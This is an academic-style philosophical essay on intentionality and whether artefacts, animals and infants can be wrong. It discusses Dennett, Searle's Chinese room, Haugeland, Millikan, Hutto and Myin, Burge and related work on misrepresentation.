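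When an owner in Panama uses a U.S. coin detector to accept balboas, what counts as a correct detection changes. Dennett describes a detector that worked in the United States for ten years before the move, and asks whether it correctly detects the first balboa it accepts in Panama or mistakes it for a quarter. We can't find out by opening it up, because a detector that a Panamanian firm had ordered for balboas would be the same inside.

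Dennett's answer depends on how the detector got to Panama. If the local holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it accepts balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one. If someone shipped it there by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean "balboa" once somebody notices that the detector is useful and keeps it for that purpose. Dennett holds that once we know this history, there is nothing more to find out about what the detector's state means.

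Fodor and Searle can accept all of this, because they think talk of a machine's "perceptions" is only a metaphor. They disagree when Dennett applies the same rules to people. Suppose Jones, who knows horses well, finds himself on a planet that has "schmorses" instead. Only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell the two apart, and the locals call their animals "horses". Jones looks out the window and sees a schmorse. Fodor and Searle would say that he either wrongly believes he is seeing a horse or rightly believes he is seeing a schmorse, unless the journey has left him too confused to believe either. They think there is a fact about which belief he has, if any, even if nobody can discover it.

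Dennett thinks Jones is a more sophisticated version of the coin detector. We can describe Jones's history with horses, his new surroundings and what his state is now good for. If these don't favour one interpretation over the other, there is no further fact about him that would.

### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett's next example is meant to weaken the feeling that people must be different. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for four hundred years. You could install it in one well-chosen spot, like a plant, but someone might build a freeway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger.

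You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete or ally with their robots. To do this, it will need to monitor its own states and report on them. When it reports what one of its states means, we should probably believe it, since we are unlikely to find better evidence.

After a century or two, the robot may be busy with projects that you never thought of. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you. But anyone who says that artefacts have only derived intentionality has to say that all its plans and opinions still get their meaning from you, because you built it to keep you safe.

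Dennett then argues that people are in a similar position. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes can't look for food or run away, but the ones that helped build bodies and brains that could do these things got copied more often. People can ignore their genes' "interests", just as the robot can ignore its owner's. If the robot's intentionality is derived because of how the robot came to exist, then ours is derived too. Dennett thinks the items on a shopping list in someone's head get their meaning the same way as those on a paper list, from their role in some larger scheme of purposes.

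We could avoid this conclusion by denying that a thing's origin matters so much, as Fred Dretske did in a letter to Dennett. He thought the robot would have no original intentionality when it left the workshop but could acquire some by learning. Dennett replied that natural selection also works by trial and error, so if learning can give a state its meaning during one animal's life, selection should be able to do the same over the life of a species. That seems fair, but it shows only that learned and inherited meanings have the same status, and Dretske could have said that both are original.

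The argument also doesn't work against Searle, because he doesn't think origins matter. He says a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He would say the robot has no beliefs, because it is just running a program.

A more obvious objection is that you wanted to reach 2401, but natural selection has no purposes to pass on. Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he says it still favours things for reasons. For example, some enzymes that help to build proteins remove wrong amino acids, leaving only about one error in 3,000. These enzymes have no concept of error, but they exist because earlier enzymes removed errors. Dennett concludes that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does.

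This stretches the word "derived". Haugeland defined derived intentionality as coming from something that already has intentionality. If selection represents nothing, our thoughts didn't get their aboutness from something that already had it, and we could just as well call it original. So whether our intentionality is derived too is partly a matter of words. The more important claim is that selection, like the owner of a coin detector, sometimes doesn't settle what a state means.

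### Nanay's objection

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that Dennett has misunderstood how natural selection works. If our intentionality comes from selection in the way a computer's comes from its programmer, selection must at least help explain why we have it. Some philosophers of biology deny that selection can explain why any organism has its traits.

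The best-known of them is Elliott Sober. Suppose that a useful mutation occurs in a sister but not in her brother. The brother dies young, and the sister has a daughter who inherits the mutation. According to Sober, the daughter has the trait because her mother passed on the mutation. Selection removed her uncle, but his death played no part in giving her the trait.

This is less damaging to Dennett than it looks. Nanay grants that Dennett needs to explain only why intentionality is present in the human population, not why a particular person has it. Sober also argues that selection can only eliminate traits, which would be a problem even for that explanation. But Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations. This is plausible, because once selection has made one improvement common, the next is much more likely to occur in an animal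 that already has the first. Nanay himself has defended a similar view for cases where resources are limited. So Dennett relies on a disputed claim about selection, but there are good arguments for it.

Nanay's other, more original objection is that explaining something isn't the same as being its source. His shirt is white partly because he managed not to spill coffee on it, but its colour isn't "derived" from his carefulness. By contrast, if a programmer designs a computer to do a certain calculation, that is enough to explain why doing the calculation is its function. Selection is enough to explain why pumping is my heart's function only if my heart is the same type of thing as the ancestral hearts that selection favoured for pumping. Nanay doubts that Dennett can say what makes them the same type.

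He can't say that they have the same function, because he is trying to explain why my heart has that function. He can't say that they look alike, because a fish's heart looks very different from ours and a malformed heart is still a heart. He could appeal to common descent, but an eagle's wing is descended from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, and a wing is not a foreleg. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because the eagle's eye seems to be the same type of thing as the amphibian's eye, which is just as old as its foreleg. Nanay thinks the only relevant difference is that selection began to favour forelimbs for doing something new, so the explanation relies on function again.

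The eagle is a good example, but I think Dennett can avoid the circle without sorting organs into types at all.

 

Under Millikan's definition, we can find the proper function of a particular eagle's wing by asking what the structures it was copied from over the last thousand generations, say, did that got them copied. The answer is that they enabled flight. The wing also descends from amphibian forelegs, but walking doesn't explain why eagles have kept their wings. The choice of a thousand generations is somewhat arbitrary, and it could change the answer for a species that had only just begun to fly.

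That wouldn't worry Dennett, who uses a similar example. The panda's "thumb" is a wrist bone that selection adapted for a new job. Dennett says it was no more really a wrist bone than it is now really a thumb. We call it a thumb because that description makes the best sense of what it does.

Nanay weakens Dennett's claim that our intentionality is derived "in just the same way" as a robot's, since a programmer can decide what her program is for. But Dennett doubts that even a designer's decision permanently settles what a thing is for. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that makes an excellent paperweight. Nanay's objection therefore doesn't refute Dennett's main conclusion, that functions and meanings are sometimes indeterminate. Nanay claims only that we can't show that computers are like us without looking at how they work, not that they can't think.

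### What Dennett must deny

Dennett must deny that there is always a fact about which content is the right one. His clearest example is adapted from Hilary Putnam. A tribe uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes, which so far has always been methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane and right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. They know no chemistry, and nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions favours either meaning. A chemistry lesson would force them to choose, but Dennett thinks that until then there is no fact about which meaning is right.

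The example is persuasive partly because the tribe can't settle the question by introspection. Many people feel that they know directly what they mean, and Kripke expresses some sympathy with this when he discusses whether someone means plus or quus. Introspection may settle what someone means by "plus", but it can't be a general answer to Dennett if it can't settle what the tribe means by "glug".

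Dennett doesn't think a word means whatever an interpreter likes. If a member of the tribe pointed at a heron and said "glug", the speaker would be wrong whether the word meant methane or any gaseous hydrocarbon.

The same reasoning applies to Haugeland's butterflies. The bird's detector might mean "poisonous", "yellow" or "whatever sets it off in normal birds". Dennett would reject the last, because a meaning that makes the bird infallible doesn't explain what the state is useful for. On both remaining readings, the bird is wrong about the striped butterflies. The readings differ on thirty others, and if they are equally good, there is no fact about whether the bird is wrong about those.

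Dennett might well prefer "poisonous", judging by what he says about another detector. Many animals, from fish to humans, are very sensitive to patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical axis. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before people built churches and bridges, almost the only thing in nature that looked like this was another animal facing the viewer. Dennett thinks "someone is looking at you" is a better account of the signal than "symmetrical pattern", because it explains what the detector is for. But he thinks it is the right account only in the sense that it is the better interpretation.

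So Dennett can accept a weaker version of Haugeland's first premise. The premise requires that a state can be wrong whatever an observer says about it. The weaker version requires only that it can be wrong on every interpretation that makes good sense of the creature. Haugeland would object that these are still our interpretations, and that the bird has no part in them.

Dennett counts Millikan on his side, and he says that nobody can be a realist about meanings without being a realist about functions. She can agree with that and still conclude, against Dennett, that there is a deeper fact about meaning, because she thinks there are facts about what a mechanism is for, and that these are facts about its past.

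Dennett claims only that meanings are indeterminate when several interpretations are equally good. Some critics may feel that his view undermines itself, because a reader could not disagree with him if there were no fact about what anyone means. But a reader who rejects his essay will normally count as rejecting it on any sensible interpretation of what she says.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle thinks intrinsic intentionality, the aboutness a state has whether or not anyone interprets it, is a fact that a theory of mind has to explain. He devised the Chinese room to show that a program can't supply it.

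Searle's immediate target was a set of programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't, even though the story doesn't say so. Some researchers claimed that these programs literally understood the stories.

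Searle imagines himself in a locked room, using an English rulebook to answer questions about stories in Chinese. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes, but eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. To people outside, they look as good as his answers to questions about English stories, but he understands only the English ones. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

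Haugeland's reply, that nobody expected the processor to understand Chinese, is a version of what Searle calls the systems reply. Searle responds that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Haugeland replied in 2002 that Searle would be implementing another mind inside his own, and that this mind could understand Chinese even if Searle didn't. David Cole has made a similar suggestion, which seems more plausible if we imagine a longer conversation. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers wouldn't be about Searle's height or breakfast.

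Searle complains that the systems reply begs the question, because the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, and he is asking whether good answers are enough. He is right that the reply doesn't show that anyone in the room understands Chinese. But it only has to show that another mind could understand Chinese even though he doesn't, because then the thought experiment doesn't prove that nobody in the room understands it.

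Searle also considers putting the computer inside a robot, where some of the symbols would come from a camera and others would move the robot's arms and legs. He argues that this makes no difference, because he could do the computer's work without knowing where the symbols came from or what they did. He would therefore say that Dennett's survival robot has no beliefs, however well it looked after its owner.

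Searle thinks a person has a brain with the right causal powers and the robot doesn't. He allows that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains were made of something other than neurons, and compares this to the question of whether photosynthesis could occur without chlorophyll. But he insists that a program only simulates what a brain does. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get them wet, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. In 2010 he restated his conclusion to cover consciousness as well, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument doesn't directly support this.

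The comparison with photosynthesis is helpful but incomplete. Chemists know what photosynthesis produces, so they could test a Martian plant for it, but Searle doesn't say which of the brain's powers produce intentionality, or how we could find out whether a Martian had them except by watching it and talking to it. The rainstorm example isn't decisive either, because a computer that simulates adding two numbers really does add them, and part of the dispute is whether understanding is more like rain or addition.

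Causal powers also don't explain why a thought has one content and not another. Even if Searle is right that Jones's brain gives him genuine thoughts, we still need to know whether he is thinking about horses or schmorses. Searle doesn't explain in the essay how a brain's powers would settle that, so Dennett can ask him the same question he asks everyone else.

### Where Haugeland stands

In 1987, Dennett listed Haugeland among the philosophers who rejected original intentionality. The two had called it promising to treat mental states as representations and deny that their aboutness is of a special, original kind. But in his essay on Dennett and Searle, Haugeland sided partly with each of them.

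He agrees with Dennett that the patterns are real. Someone who predicts what the survival robot will do by asking what it wants and believes has learned something about the robot. He agrees with Searle that this isn't enough for genuine intentionality. But he thinks genuine intentionality also requires understanding and responsibility, not a biological power.

Searle and Haugeland disagree about dogs. Searle thinks it natural to credit dogs with beliefs, because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are. Haugeland thinks a dog has only ersatz intentionality, whatever it is made of, because it isn't committed to any standard that its findings have to meet. By the same reasoning, a Martian with no neurons could have genuine intentionality if it took responsibility for getting things right.

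Haugeland doubts that any computer could do this, partly because a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. The survival robot makes that reason look weaker, because a machine that can't disobey its program might still reject the purpose for which someone wrote it. If the robot stops protecting its owner, it has abandoned that purpose, but it may have run its program perfectly. Similarly, people who decide not to have children don't break any laws of biology.

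Haugeland would want to know why the robot changed its plans. Perhaps it had come to think that protecting its owner was a mistake, or perhaps the other robot's signals just happened to change the result of its calculations. We could look for evidence, for instance by checking whether it went back to its owner after discovering that the other robot had lied. Dennett and Haugeland could both accept this test. But Dennett would say that if the robot behaved in such ways consistently enough, that would be all there was to its having changed its mind for a reason. Haugeland would say that the behaviour was evidence of a commitment, which the robot might still lack.

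## Positions on which aboutness comes in kinds or degrees

Haugeland's word "ersatz" suggests that an animal's state either is about the world or only looks as if it were. Some philosophers reject this choice without agreeing with Dennett that there is nothing deeper than a good interpretation. They think a bird's state really is about the butterfly in front of it, but in a more limited way than a naturalist's belief is, and they disagree about the limits. Toribio thinks the bird can be wrong without being at fault. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think the bird is directed at butterflies but can't represent them truly or falsely. Tyler Burge thinks many animals can see things accurately or inaccurately without being committed to anything.

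### Being wrong without being answerable

Toribio imagines that an optical illusion makes her see ten steps outside her house when there are twelve, and she falls. Her eyes and brain are working as they should, but she has misrepresented the steps. If she had seen all twelve and fallen because of arthritis, her body would have malfunctioned, but she would not have misrepresented the steps. A neural accident might also give her double vision, and that malfunction would cause her to misrepresent the steps.

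She calls the first case "mindless misrepresentation", which means being wrong without being answerable for it. She contrasts it with "cognitive error", such as the logician Joe's claim about the size of St. Louis, where he should have done better.

| Case | Malfunction? | Misrepresentation? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis causes a fall | yes | no | no |
| Neural accident causes double vision | yes | yes | no |
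| Illusion hides two steps | no | yes | no |
| Healthy bird avoids a harmless yellow butterfly | no | yes | no |
| Joe gets the size of St. Louis wrong | no | yes | yes |

Toribio finds a similar division in Anglo-American criminal law, which normally convicts people only if they committed a criminal act with a guilty mind. Mrs. Griffiths, who was 85 and had dementia, suffocated her sleeping granddaughter because she took the baby for a wild animal. The law does not hold her responsible, because her mind was not working properly. Ngok Keir, who lived in Sudan, heard noises outside his house and threw a fish spear at what he assumed was a monkey. He killed a woman who was harvesting grain. His mind was working properly, but he had made a mistake. The court found him not guilty because monkeys often raided the crops there and it was legal to spear them.

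The parallel helps more with the steps than with the bird. The court could ask whether Keir, a responsible person with a good excuse, should have looked before he threw the spear. It makes no sense to ask whether the bird should have looked more carefully, because a bird isn't the sort of creature that needs an excuse. Someone who misses two steps is like Keir, since she can go back, count twelve and admit that she was wrong. Haugeland could say that their errors count as mistakes only because they can take responsibility for what they see.

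Toribio's best reply is that a mistake is still a mistake when whoever made it can't correct it. There were twelve steps before she went back to count them, and she would still have seen the wrong number if the fall had killed her. This seems right about people. To extend it to the bird, she has to say what the bird's state represents, and she uses teleosemantics to do so. The species came to use yellow as a sign of poison, so the bird is wrong when it sees yellow and there is no poison.

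Toribio's version of this idea is too simple, because she equates the signal's being right with its success in foraging. But someone who mistakenly saw ten steps would have misrepresented them even if she grabbed the handrail and got down safely. Toribio would do better to follow Millikan, who separates the condition for success from success itself.

She concedes to Haugeland that biology can't explain cognitive error, because the truth of what Joe says doesn't depend on what he achieves by saying it. She calls this the "hard problem of normativity" and suggests that solving it may require a scientific explanation of responsibility. She also concedes that mindless misrepresentation breaks only a factual rule, like the one the moon "follows". Haugeland could reply that breaking such a rule isn't a mistake.

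Haugeland and Toribio disagree about what the bird's response means, as well as about whether to call its failure "misrepresentation". Haugeland claims that the response can mean only whatever sets it off in normal birds, while Toribio thinks it means that the butterfly is poisonous.

### Directedness without truth or falsity

Hutto and Myin agree with Haugeland that nothing in the bird is true or false, but they don't conclude that its aboutness is fake. They call it "ur-intentionality", from the German prefix for something original or primitive. A frog is directed at flies because natural selection shaped frogs to respond to flies. A frog that snaps at a pellet has missed its target, but the snap is no more false than an archer's missed shot. So Hutto and Myin reject the first premise of Haugeland's argument, at least if being wrong about something means representing it falsely.

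Their main reason is what Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, call the hard problem of content. A state with content represents the world as being a certain way, so it can be true or accurate. A scientific explanation of content must start with things that science already recognises. One candidate is covariation, such as that between a tree's rings and its age, but a missing ring may mislead a forester without being an error by the tree. Another is similarity of structure, but if the cracks in a dry pond happened to match the streets of a town, they still wouldn't be an accurate map of it. Neither covariation nor similarity amounts to content, because neither includes a standard that the rings or the cracks could fail to meet.

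Hutto and Myin accept that biological functions set a standard by which an animal's response can succeed or fail, but deny that functions explain truth. They think we can fully explain how a frog catches flies without supposing that anything in the frog describes a fly. They also think content requires the kind of standard that language users accept when, in the philosopher Huw Price's words, they "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves". This is close to what Haugeland calls commitment.

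In *The natural origins of content*, Hutto and Satne (2015) trace content to social practices, which looks circular. Learning a practice takes intelligence, which seems to require aboutness. If aboutness always involves content, people must have had content before they could learn the practices that are supposed to explain it. Hutto and Satne therefore deny that aboutness always involves content. A baby who can't yet represent anything truly or falsely might still be directed at her mother's face and at the toy her mother is holding, and this might be enough for her to start learning.

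Some critics object that if the hard problem defeats teleosemantics, it must defeat the social account as well. Hutto and Myin reply that the problem is impossibly hard only for people who use too few resources, and that they themselves can also draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but naming more sciences doesn't yet explain how content arises. Rowlands (2015), in *Hard Problems of Intentionality*, objects that Hutto and Satne don't explain how to get from ur-intentionality to content. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, adds that they should explain the origins of states that have content but fall short of beliefs and desires.

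The social account also faces Haugeland's objection that a whole community can be wrong about water. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, point out that Hutto and Satne seem to agree, since they say that people engaged in "truth-telling practices" are correct or incorrect according to how things are, whatever the community thinks. But then Hutto and Satne have to explain how social conformity could have developed into a practice with that standard.

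### Whether biology supplies more than covariation

Mann and Pain allow that the hard problem may be a difficulty for Dretske's and Neander's theories, but they think Millikan's avoids it because she starts with the user of a signal rather than with covariation. They distinguish signals from cues. Smoke is a cue because people use it to find fires, but fires don't produce it for that purpose. People can therefore misread smoke, but it can't be false. A bee's dance is a signal, because dancing and following dances evolved together. The bees that follow a dance fly to a certain place, and their flight succeeds in the normal way only if there is food there. The dance is therefore supposed to correspond to food at that place, and it is false if there is none. Mann and Pain call this correspondence a "mapping".

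Hutto and Myin also object that selection can't make a state represent its object in a particular way, as when someone thinks of Jones as Jones and not as the Mad Strangler. They think a state must do this to have content. If the frog's ancestors survived by eating flies, and the flies were small dark things, then they survived by eating small dark things. Both descriptions are true, so the frog's history doesn't determine whether it represents its prey as flies or as small dark things.

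Mann and Pain reply that a state can be true or false without representing its object under a description. Suppose Fred is only mildly interested when he reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died. Later his grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a much-loved neighbour, has died, and Fred is upset. He doesn't know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. One explanation is that Fred thinks of one man in two ways. Millikan's alternative is that he has two mental files about the man, and the newspaper story went into only one. His two beliefs are true in the same circumstances but affect him differently because they are linked to different memories.

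This answers the puzzle about Fred well, but it doesn't settle what the frog represents. Having two files on one object wouldn't help, because Twain and Clemens are the same man, while a pellet is small and dark without being food. Mann and Pain still need Millikan's argument that the needs of the system using a signal determine what the signal means.

They also worry that the dispute is purely verbal. Both sides agree that the frog's visual system and its snapping reflex evolved together and that something has gone wrong when the frog snaps at a shadow. Millikan says the signal is false, and Hutto and Myin say only that the frog has missed its target. Hutto's earlier paper *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* gives this suspicion some support. He argued there that an animal's most basic states must have correctness conditions, because otherwise they wouldn't have content at all. He denied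 that they had truth conditions and explained their correctness with a modest version of Millikan's theory. With Myin, he now denies that such states have content, but his use of the word "content" seems to have changed more than his view of animals.

An example in the same paper suggests a difference that is more than verbal. An infant may represent a glass in front of her, and her mother behind her, but be unable to represent the glass as behind her. An adult who can think the first two things can also think the third. If content requires this ability to recombine ideas, psychologists can test whether an animal has it. But the infant doesn't obviously need this ability in order to be wrong. If an echo misled her and she turned the wrong way to find her mother, we would naturally say she was wrong about where her mother was, even if she couldn't represent a glass as being there.

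Mann and Pain are right that the two sides agree about most of what happens in the frog. The remaining question is whether falsity requires more than the absence of the condition a response relies on. Hutto and Myin need to say what more it requires without assuming that the standards of language are the only standards of truth.

### Skilled intentionality

Kiverstein and Rietveld agree that aboutness can exist without content, but they think Hutto and Satne make it too easy to have. If being directed at flies means having a response that flies and similar things set off, then missile guidance systems and thermostats can have much the same kind of directedness.

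They instead propose "skilled intentionality", an individual's selective openness and responsiveness to affordances. Affordances are the possibilities for action that an environment offers to creatures with the right abilities. A girl who can't ride a bicycle may know that people ride them. Once she learns, the pedals and handlebars offer her possibilities she can act on herself.

An animal is usually ready to respond to several affordances at once. For example, when a rabbit nibbling a carrot hears a rustle in the bushes, the carrot starts to matter less to it and a nearby hole matters more. Kiverstein and Rietveld think we can't understand this change by considering each trigger separately, because it depends on what the rabbit needs and cares about.

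Kiverstein and Rietveld use this account to reject the label "ersatz". Haugeland said that an animal's standards come from outside it, much as a heart has the function of pumping without holding itself to any standard. Kiverstein and Rietveld reply with the anthropologist Tim Ingold's example of the weaver bird, which can knit its nest well or badly and adjusts when it is not handling the materials well enough. They say that its standards come from its own practical understanding of what it can do with the materials. They grant that only humans are concerned with truth, but think Haugeland sets the bar for real intentionality too high by treating truth as the only relevant standard.

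The weaver bird is a better example for Kiverstein and Rietveld than the bird that avoids yellow butterflies, because it corrects its work as it goes. But a thermostat also acts to reduce the difference between the actual temperature and the one on its dial, so correction alone doesn't show that the standard belongs to the animal. Kiverstein and Rietveld need their further claim that a skilled animal feels a tension when things are going badly and acts to reduce it. Experiments on whether animals monitor their own errors bear on this claim.

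Even if the bird feels such a tension, Haugeland could say that it cares only about the nest, so a weak strand of grass that looks strong matters to it only if the strand makes the nest harder to build or less secure. Kiverstein and Rietveld could accept this and still call the bird's skill a kind of aboutness. They and Haugeland would then disagree mostly about whether "intentionality" should apply to caring about success as well as caring about truth. But whether animals have standards of their own is a substantive question, and if they do, Haugeland would have to withdraw his comparison with the heart.

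### Giving up content altogether

A more radical response to the hard problem is to conclude that there is no content to explain. Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, asks why philosophers should respond to failed attempts to explain content by trying again. He wants them to take seriously "global content eliminativism", the view that nothing is about anything. This goes further than the better-known view of Paul and Patricia Churchland, who deny that people's minds contain beliefs with content but needn't deny that a community's language has content.

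Veit draws on Alex Rosenberg, who thinks language creates the illusion that thoughts are about things. According to Rosenberg, neuroscientists have found that the brain stores information by rewiring connections between neurons or switching on genes that produce new ones. He concludes that the brain "does everything without thinking about anything at all". But this doesn't follow from the findings alone, since a book is made by putting ink on paper and can still be about Napoleon.

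Eliminativists agree with Haugeland that the bird isn't wrong about the butterfly, but they think the same is true of people. If so, there is no genuine intentionality for the bird's ersatz kind to imitate. The disagreement is substantive, because eliminativism implies that a naturalist who labels a harmless butterfly "poisonous" hasn't said anything false.

Eliminativism seems to undermine itself, because anyone who accepts it apparently believes it is true, but it implies that nobody has beliefs about anything. Rosenberg admits that eliminativists will need an answer to this. Veit replies that nobody has given a good reason to think they can't find one. He adds that philosophers haven't agreed on what truth is, and that affordances might help eliminativists develop their own account of knowledge. This is a reasonable case for developing the view, but not for accepting it. Without such an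 account, Veit can't say what it would be for his view to be right. The failure to explain content is also only weak evidence that content doesn't exist. People failed for centuries to explain how children inherit their parents' traits, and it would have been wrong to conclude from this that children didn't inherit them.

Veit thinks neuroscientists could manage without content because they often use "representation" loosely to mean mere correlation or similarity. Burge draws almost the opposite conclusion from the psychology of vision.

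### How perception can be accurate without reflection

Burge thinks the main task of perception is to overcome a problem about the causes of sensory signals, according to a review of his *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). The same pattern of light on the retina could come from many things, such as a small object nearby or a large one further away. The male hoverfly doesn't solve this problem. He chases a half-degree spot, which could be something 6 millimetres across at 0.7 metres or a 60-centimetre bird at 70 metres.

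An animal solves part of the problem if it has size constancy, the ability to see a thing as the same size at different distances. The geometry is simple. For fairly small angles measured in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees),

size ≈ distance × angle

Suppose a wolf sees a deer one metre tall. The deer takes up an angle of 0.1 radians at 10 metres and 0.05 radians at 20 metres. The image shrinks by half, but if the wolf's visual system also registers distance, it has enough information to recover the deer's size, because 10 × 0.1 and 20 × 0.05 both equal 1 metre. A real visual system doesn't have to multiply numbers, but it needs some process with roughly this result.

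The same process can produce errors. In an Ames room, one far corner is much further away than the other, but the room looks rectangular through a peephole. Suppose two people, each 1.8 metres tall, stand in these corners, 4 metres and 8 metres from the viewer. The further person takes up an angle of about 0.225 radians. If the viewer's visual system registers both people as 4 metres away, the further person will look about 0.9 metres tall, since 4 × 0.225 is 0.9. The viewer has misperceived that person's size, though her visual system is working normally.

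Burge thinks that constancies of size, shape and colour distinguish perceiving things from merely registering stimulation. As a wolf approaches a deer, the deer's image on the wolf's retina grows, but the wolf's perception of size stays the same. This gives us reason to say that the perception is about the size of the deer and not the size of the image. Psychologists explain such states by asking how an animal comes to perceive its surroundings accurately or inaccurately. We could also call an amoeba's response to light accurate, but that would add nothing to an explanation of how the light affects it. For Burge, this is a difference in kind, even though anatomy varies continuously from amoebas to humans.

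These processes are automatic and unconscious, so the animal doesn't have to reflect or carry them out deliberately. Burge says that a visual system no more represents the principles by which it works than the solar system represents Kepler's laws. He opposes the view that the conditions for objective representation "must be represented by the individual", as *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* puts it. The English philosopher P. F. Strawson, for example, held that people can pick out a particular object only if they can apply general principles for deciding when it is the same object. Burge objects that this makes perception depend on sophisticated thought, which would exclude young children and most animals.

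Haugeland's walker, who must insist that deer don't turn into cows, looks rather like Strawson's thinker. Haugeland could say that the walker's commitment isn't another representation. But she still has to do something before her states can be about the animal, and Burge thinks a perceiver doesn't have to do anything of this kind.

Burge agrees with Haugeland that accuracy isn't the same as biological success, and says there is a "root mismatch" between error and biological failure. Suppose an animal's predator detector often goes off when there is no predator, but this makes the animal stronger and more agile. The false alarms are errors even though they increase its fitness. The example is a good objection to anyone who equates accuracy with benefit, but Millikan would also call the alarms false, because there was no predator to escape from. Mann and Pain report Millikan's complaint that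 Burge doesn't adequately define the richer standard he thinks her theory misses.

Burge's own account may need more biology than the talk of mismatch suggests. A surveyor's instrument can also combine distance and angle to measure a tree, but nobody thinks it sees the tree. Burge can reply that perception belongs to a whole animal, which uses it to eat, navigate and escape danger. Psychologists also appeal to such activities when they decide which of many possible causes a perceptual state represents. This is consistent with Burge's view that biological needs help determine what a state is about, but it means that constancy alone doesn't explain the state's content. Springle, in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, argues that Burge's defence of accuracy conditions fails, though she thinks his strategy may support a different view of representation.

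Burge and Toribio would also count the bird's errors differently. Burge thinks that perceptual systems represent only a few kinds of attribute, such as shape, brightness and colour, so the bird might see a butterfly as yellow but not as poisonous. If the bird has colour constancy and sees the striped butterflies as yellow, it would be wrong about the 5 striped ones in the earlier count of 1,000. Toribio takes the bird's state to mean "poisonous", which gives 35 errors. Hutto and Myin could accept that the bird's response failed 35 times, but they would not call these failures errors.

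Even five errors would refute Haugeland's claim that a healthy bird in good light can't be wrong about a butterfly. Burge denies premise 4 of Haugeland's argument, that the only standards an animal could have are those that selection supplies. Haugeland would reply that the psychologists apply the standard of accuracy and the bird does not. But psychologists also have to explain why the bird avoided the striped butterfly. If they are right that it did so because it saw yellow where there was none, it was wrong about the butterfly's colour even though it held itself to no standard.

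## Whether aboutness requires accountability, and whether any animal shows it

Haugeland holds that a creature without accountability can be unsuccessful but not wrong. He and Burge could therefore agree about everything a bird sees and does and still disagree about whether it is ever wrong.

### Why "wrong" might collapse into "unsuccessful"

Haugeland concludes that a creature must supply its own standard of correctness, by requiring its findings to fit the object even when it could succeed without doing so. If the standard came from the people who use or interpret the creature, the creature would be like the coin detector in Panama, where a change of owner changed what counted as an error. If the standard came from what benefited the creature or its ancestors, falling short of it would seem to mean only that the creature missed a benefit, not that it was wrong.

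The commuter who caught the train only because it was late will change his mind about when it leaves if he sees a timetable, even though his mistake did him no harm. The commuter whose tyre burst will go on believing that it leaves at six. If they let results decide what to believe, he would keep his false belief and she would give up her true one. We could then describe both of them fully by saying what worked and what didn't, and calling a belief "wrong" would add nothing.

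Haugeland's account describes well what accountable creatures do, but it doesn't prove that other creatures can't be wrong. Its weak point is the claim about benefit. Millikan distinguishes success from the condition that success depended on, so she can say that a bird's signal was false even when the bird wasn't harmed by it. Haugeland can object that we picked out this condition only by asking what was good for birds, but whether a butterfly is poisonous doesn't depend on why we are interested in its poison.

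### Infants, and adults who never question anything

A baby who reaches behind a cushion for a toy seems to have the toy in mind, though she has never committed herself to a standard. Burge made this sort of objection to Strawson, and Hurley warns more generally that we should not "overintellectualize the mind". She thinks an animal can occupy an island of practical rationality, meaning that it has reasons for what it does in one kind of situation but can't apply them elsewhere.

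As Danón (2018) notes in *Neo-Pragmatism, Primitive Intentionality and Animal Minds*, Haugeland admitted in 1990 that his social account left no room for intentional states in animals that take no part in practices with norms. His later account replaced conformity with commitment, which babies seem to lack as well.

He could say that babies count because they will grow up to be committed adults. But what a baby will do at twenty doesn't seem to affect whether she is thinking about a toy now. He could also say that she shares in the accountability of the adults who look after and correct her. But people also look after and correct dogs, so this reply would count many of the animals he wants to exclude.

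A better reply is that babies are more accountable than they look. In 2015, the psychologists Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a solid wall or to float. The babies then explored that toy more than a new one. They tended to bang it if it had seemed to pass through the wall and to drop it if it had seemed to float. Jasmin Perez and Feigenson later found that babies lost this interest if they saw an explanation, such as an opening in the wall.

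The babies' behaviour looks like an early form of what Haugeland asks for. They treated an event as impossible and investigated it until they had an explanation, though nobody rewarded them for caring about it. They also banged the toy in one case and dropped it in the other, which a sceptic can't easily explain by saying that novelty attracts babies and that the explanation made the event less novel.

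Adults who never question their framework raise a different difficulty. A medieval farmer might never have doubted that the sun went round the earth, but he surely had thoughts about the sun. Haugeland's concession that not everyone needs authentic responsibility helps here. The farmer could check whether a field was dry enough to plough and change his mind about it, and other people could question the framework he took for granted.

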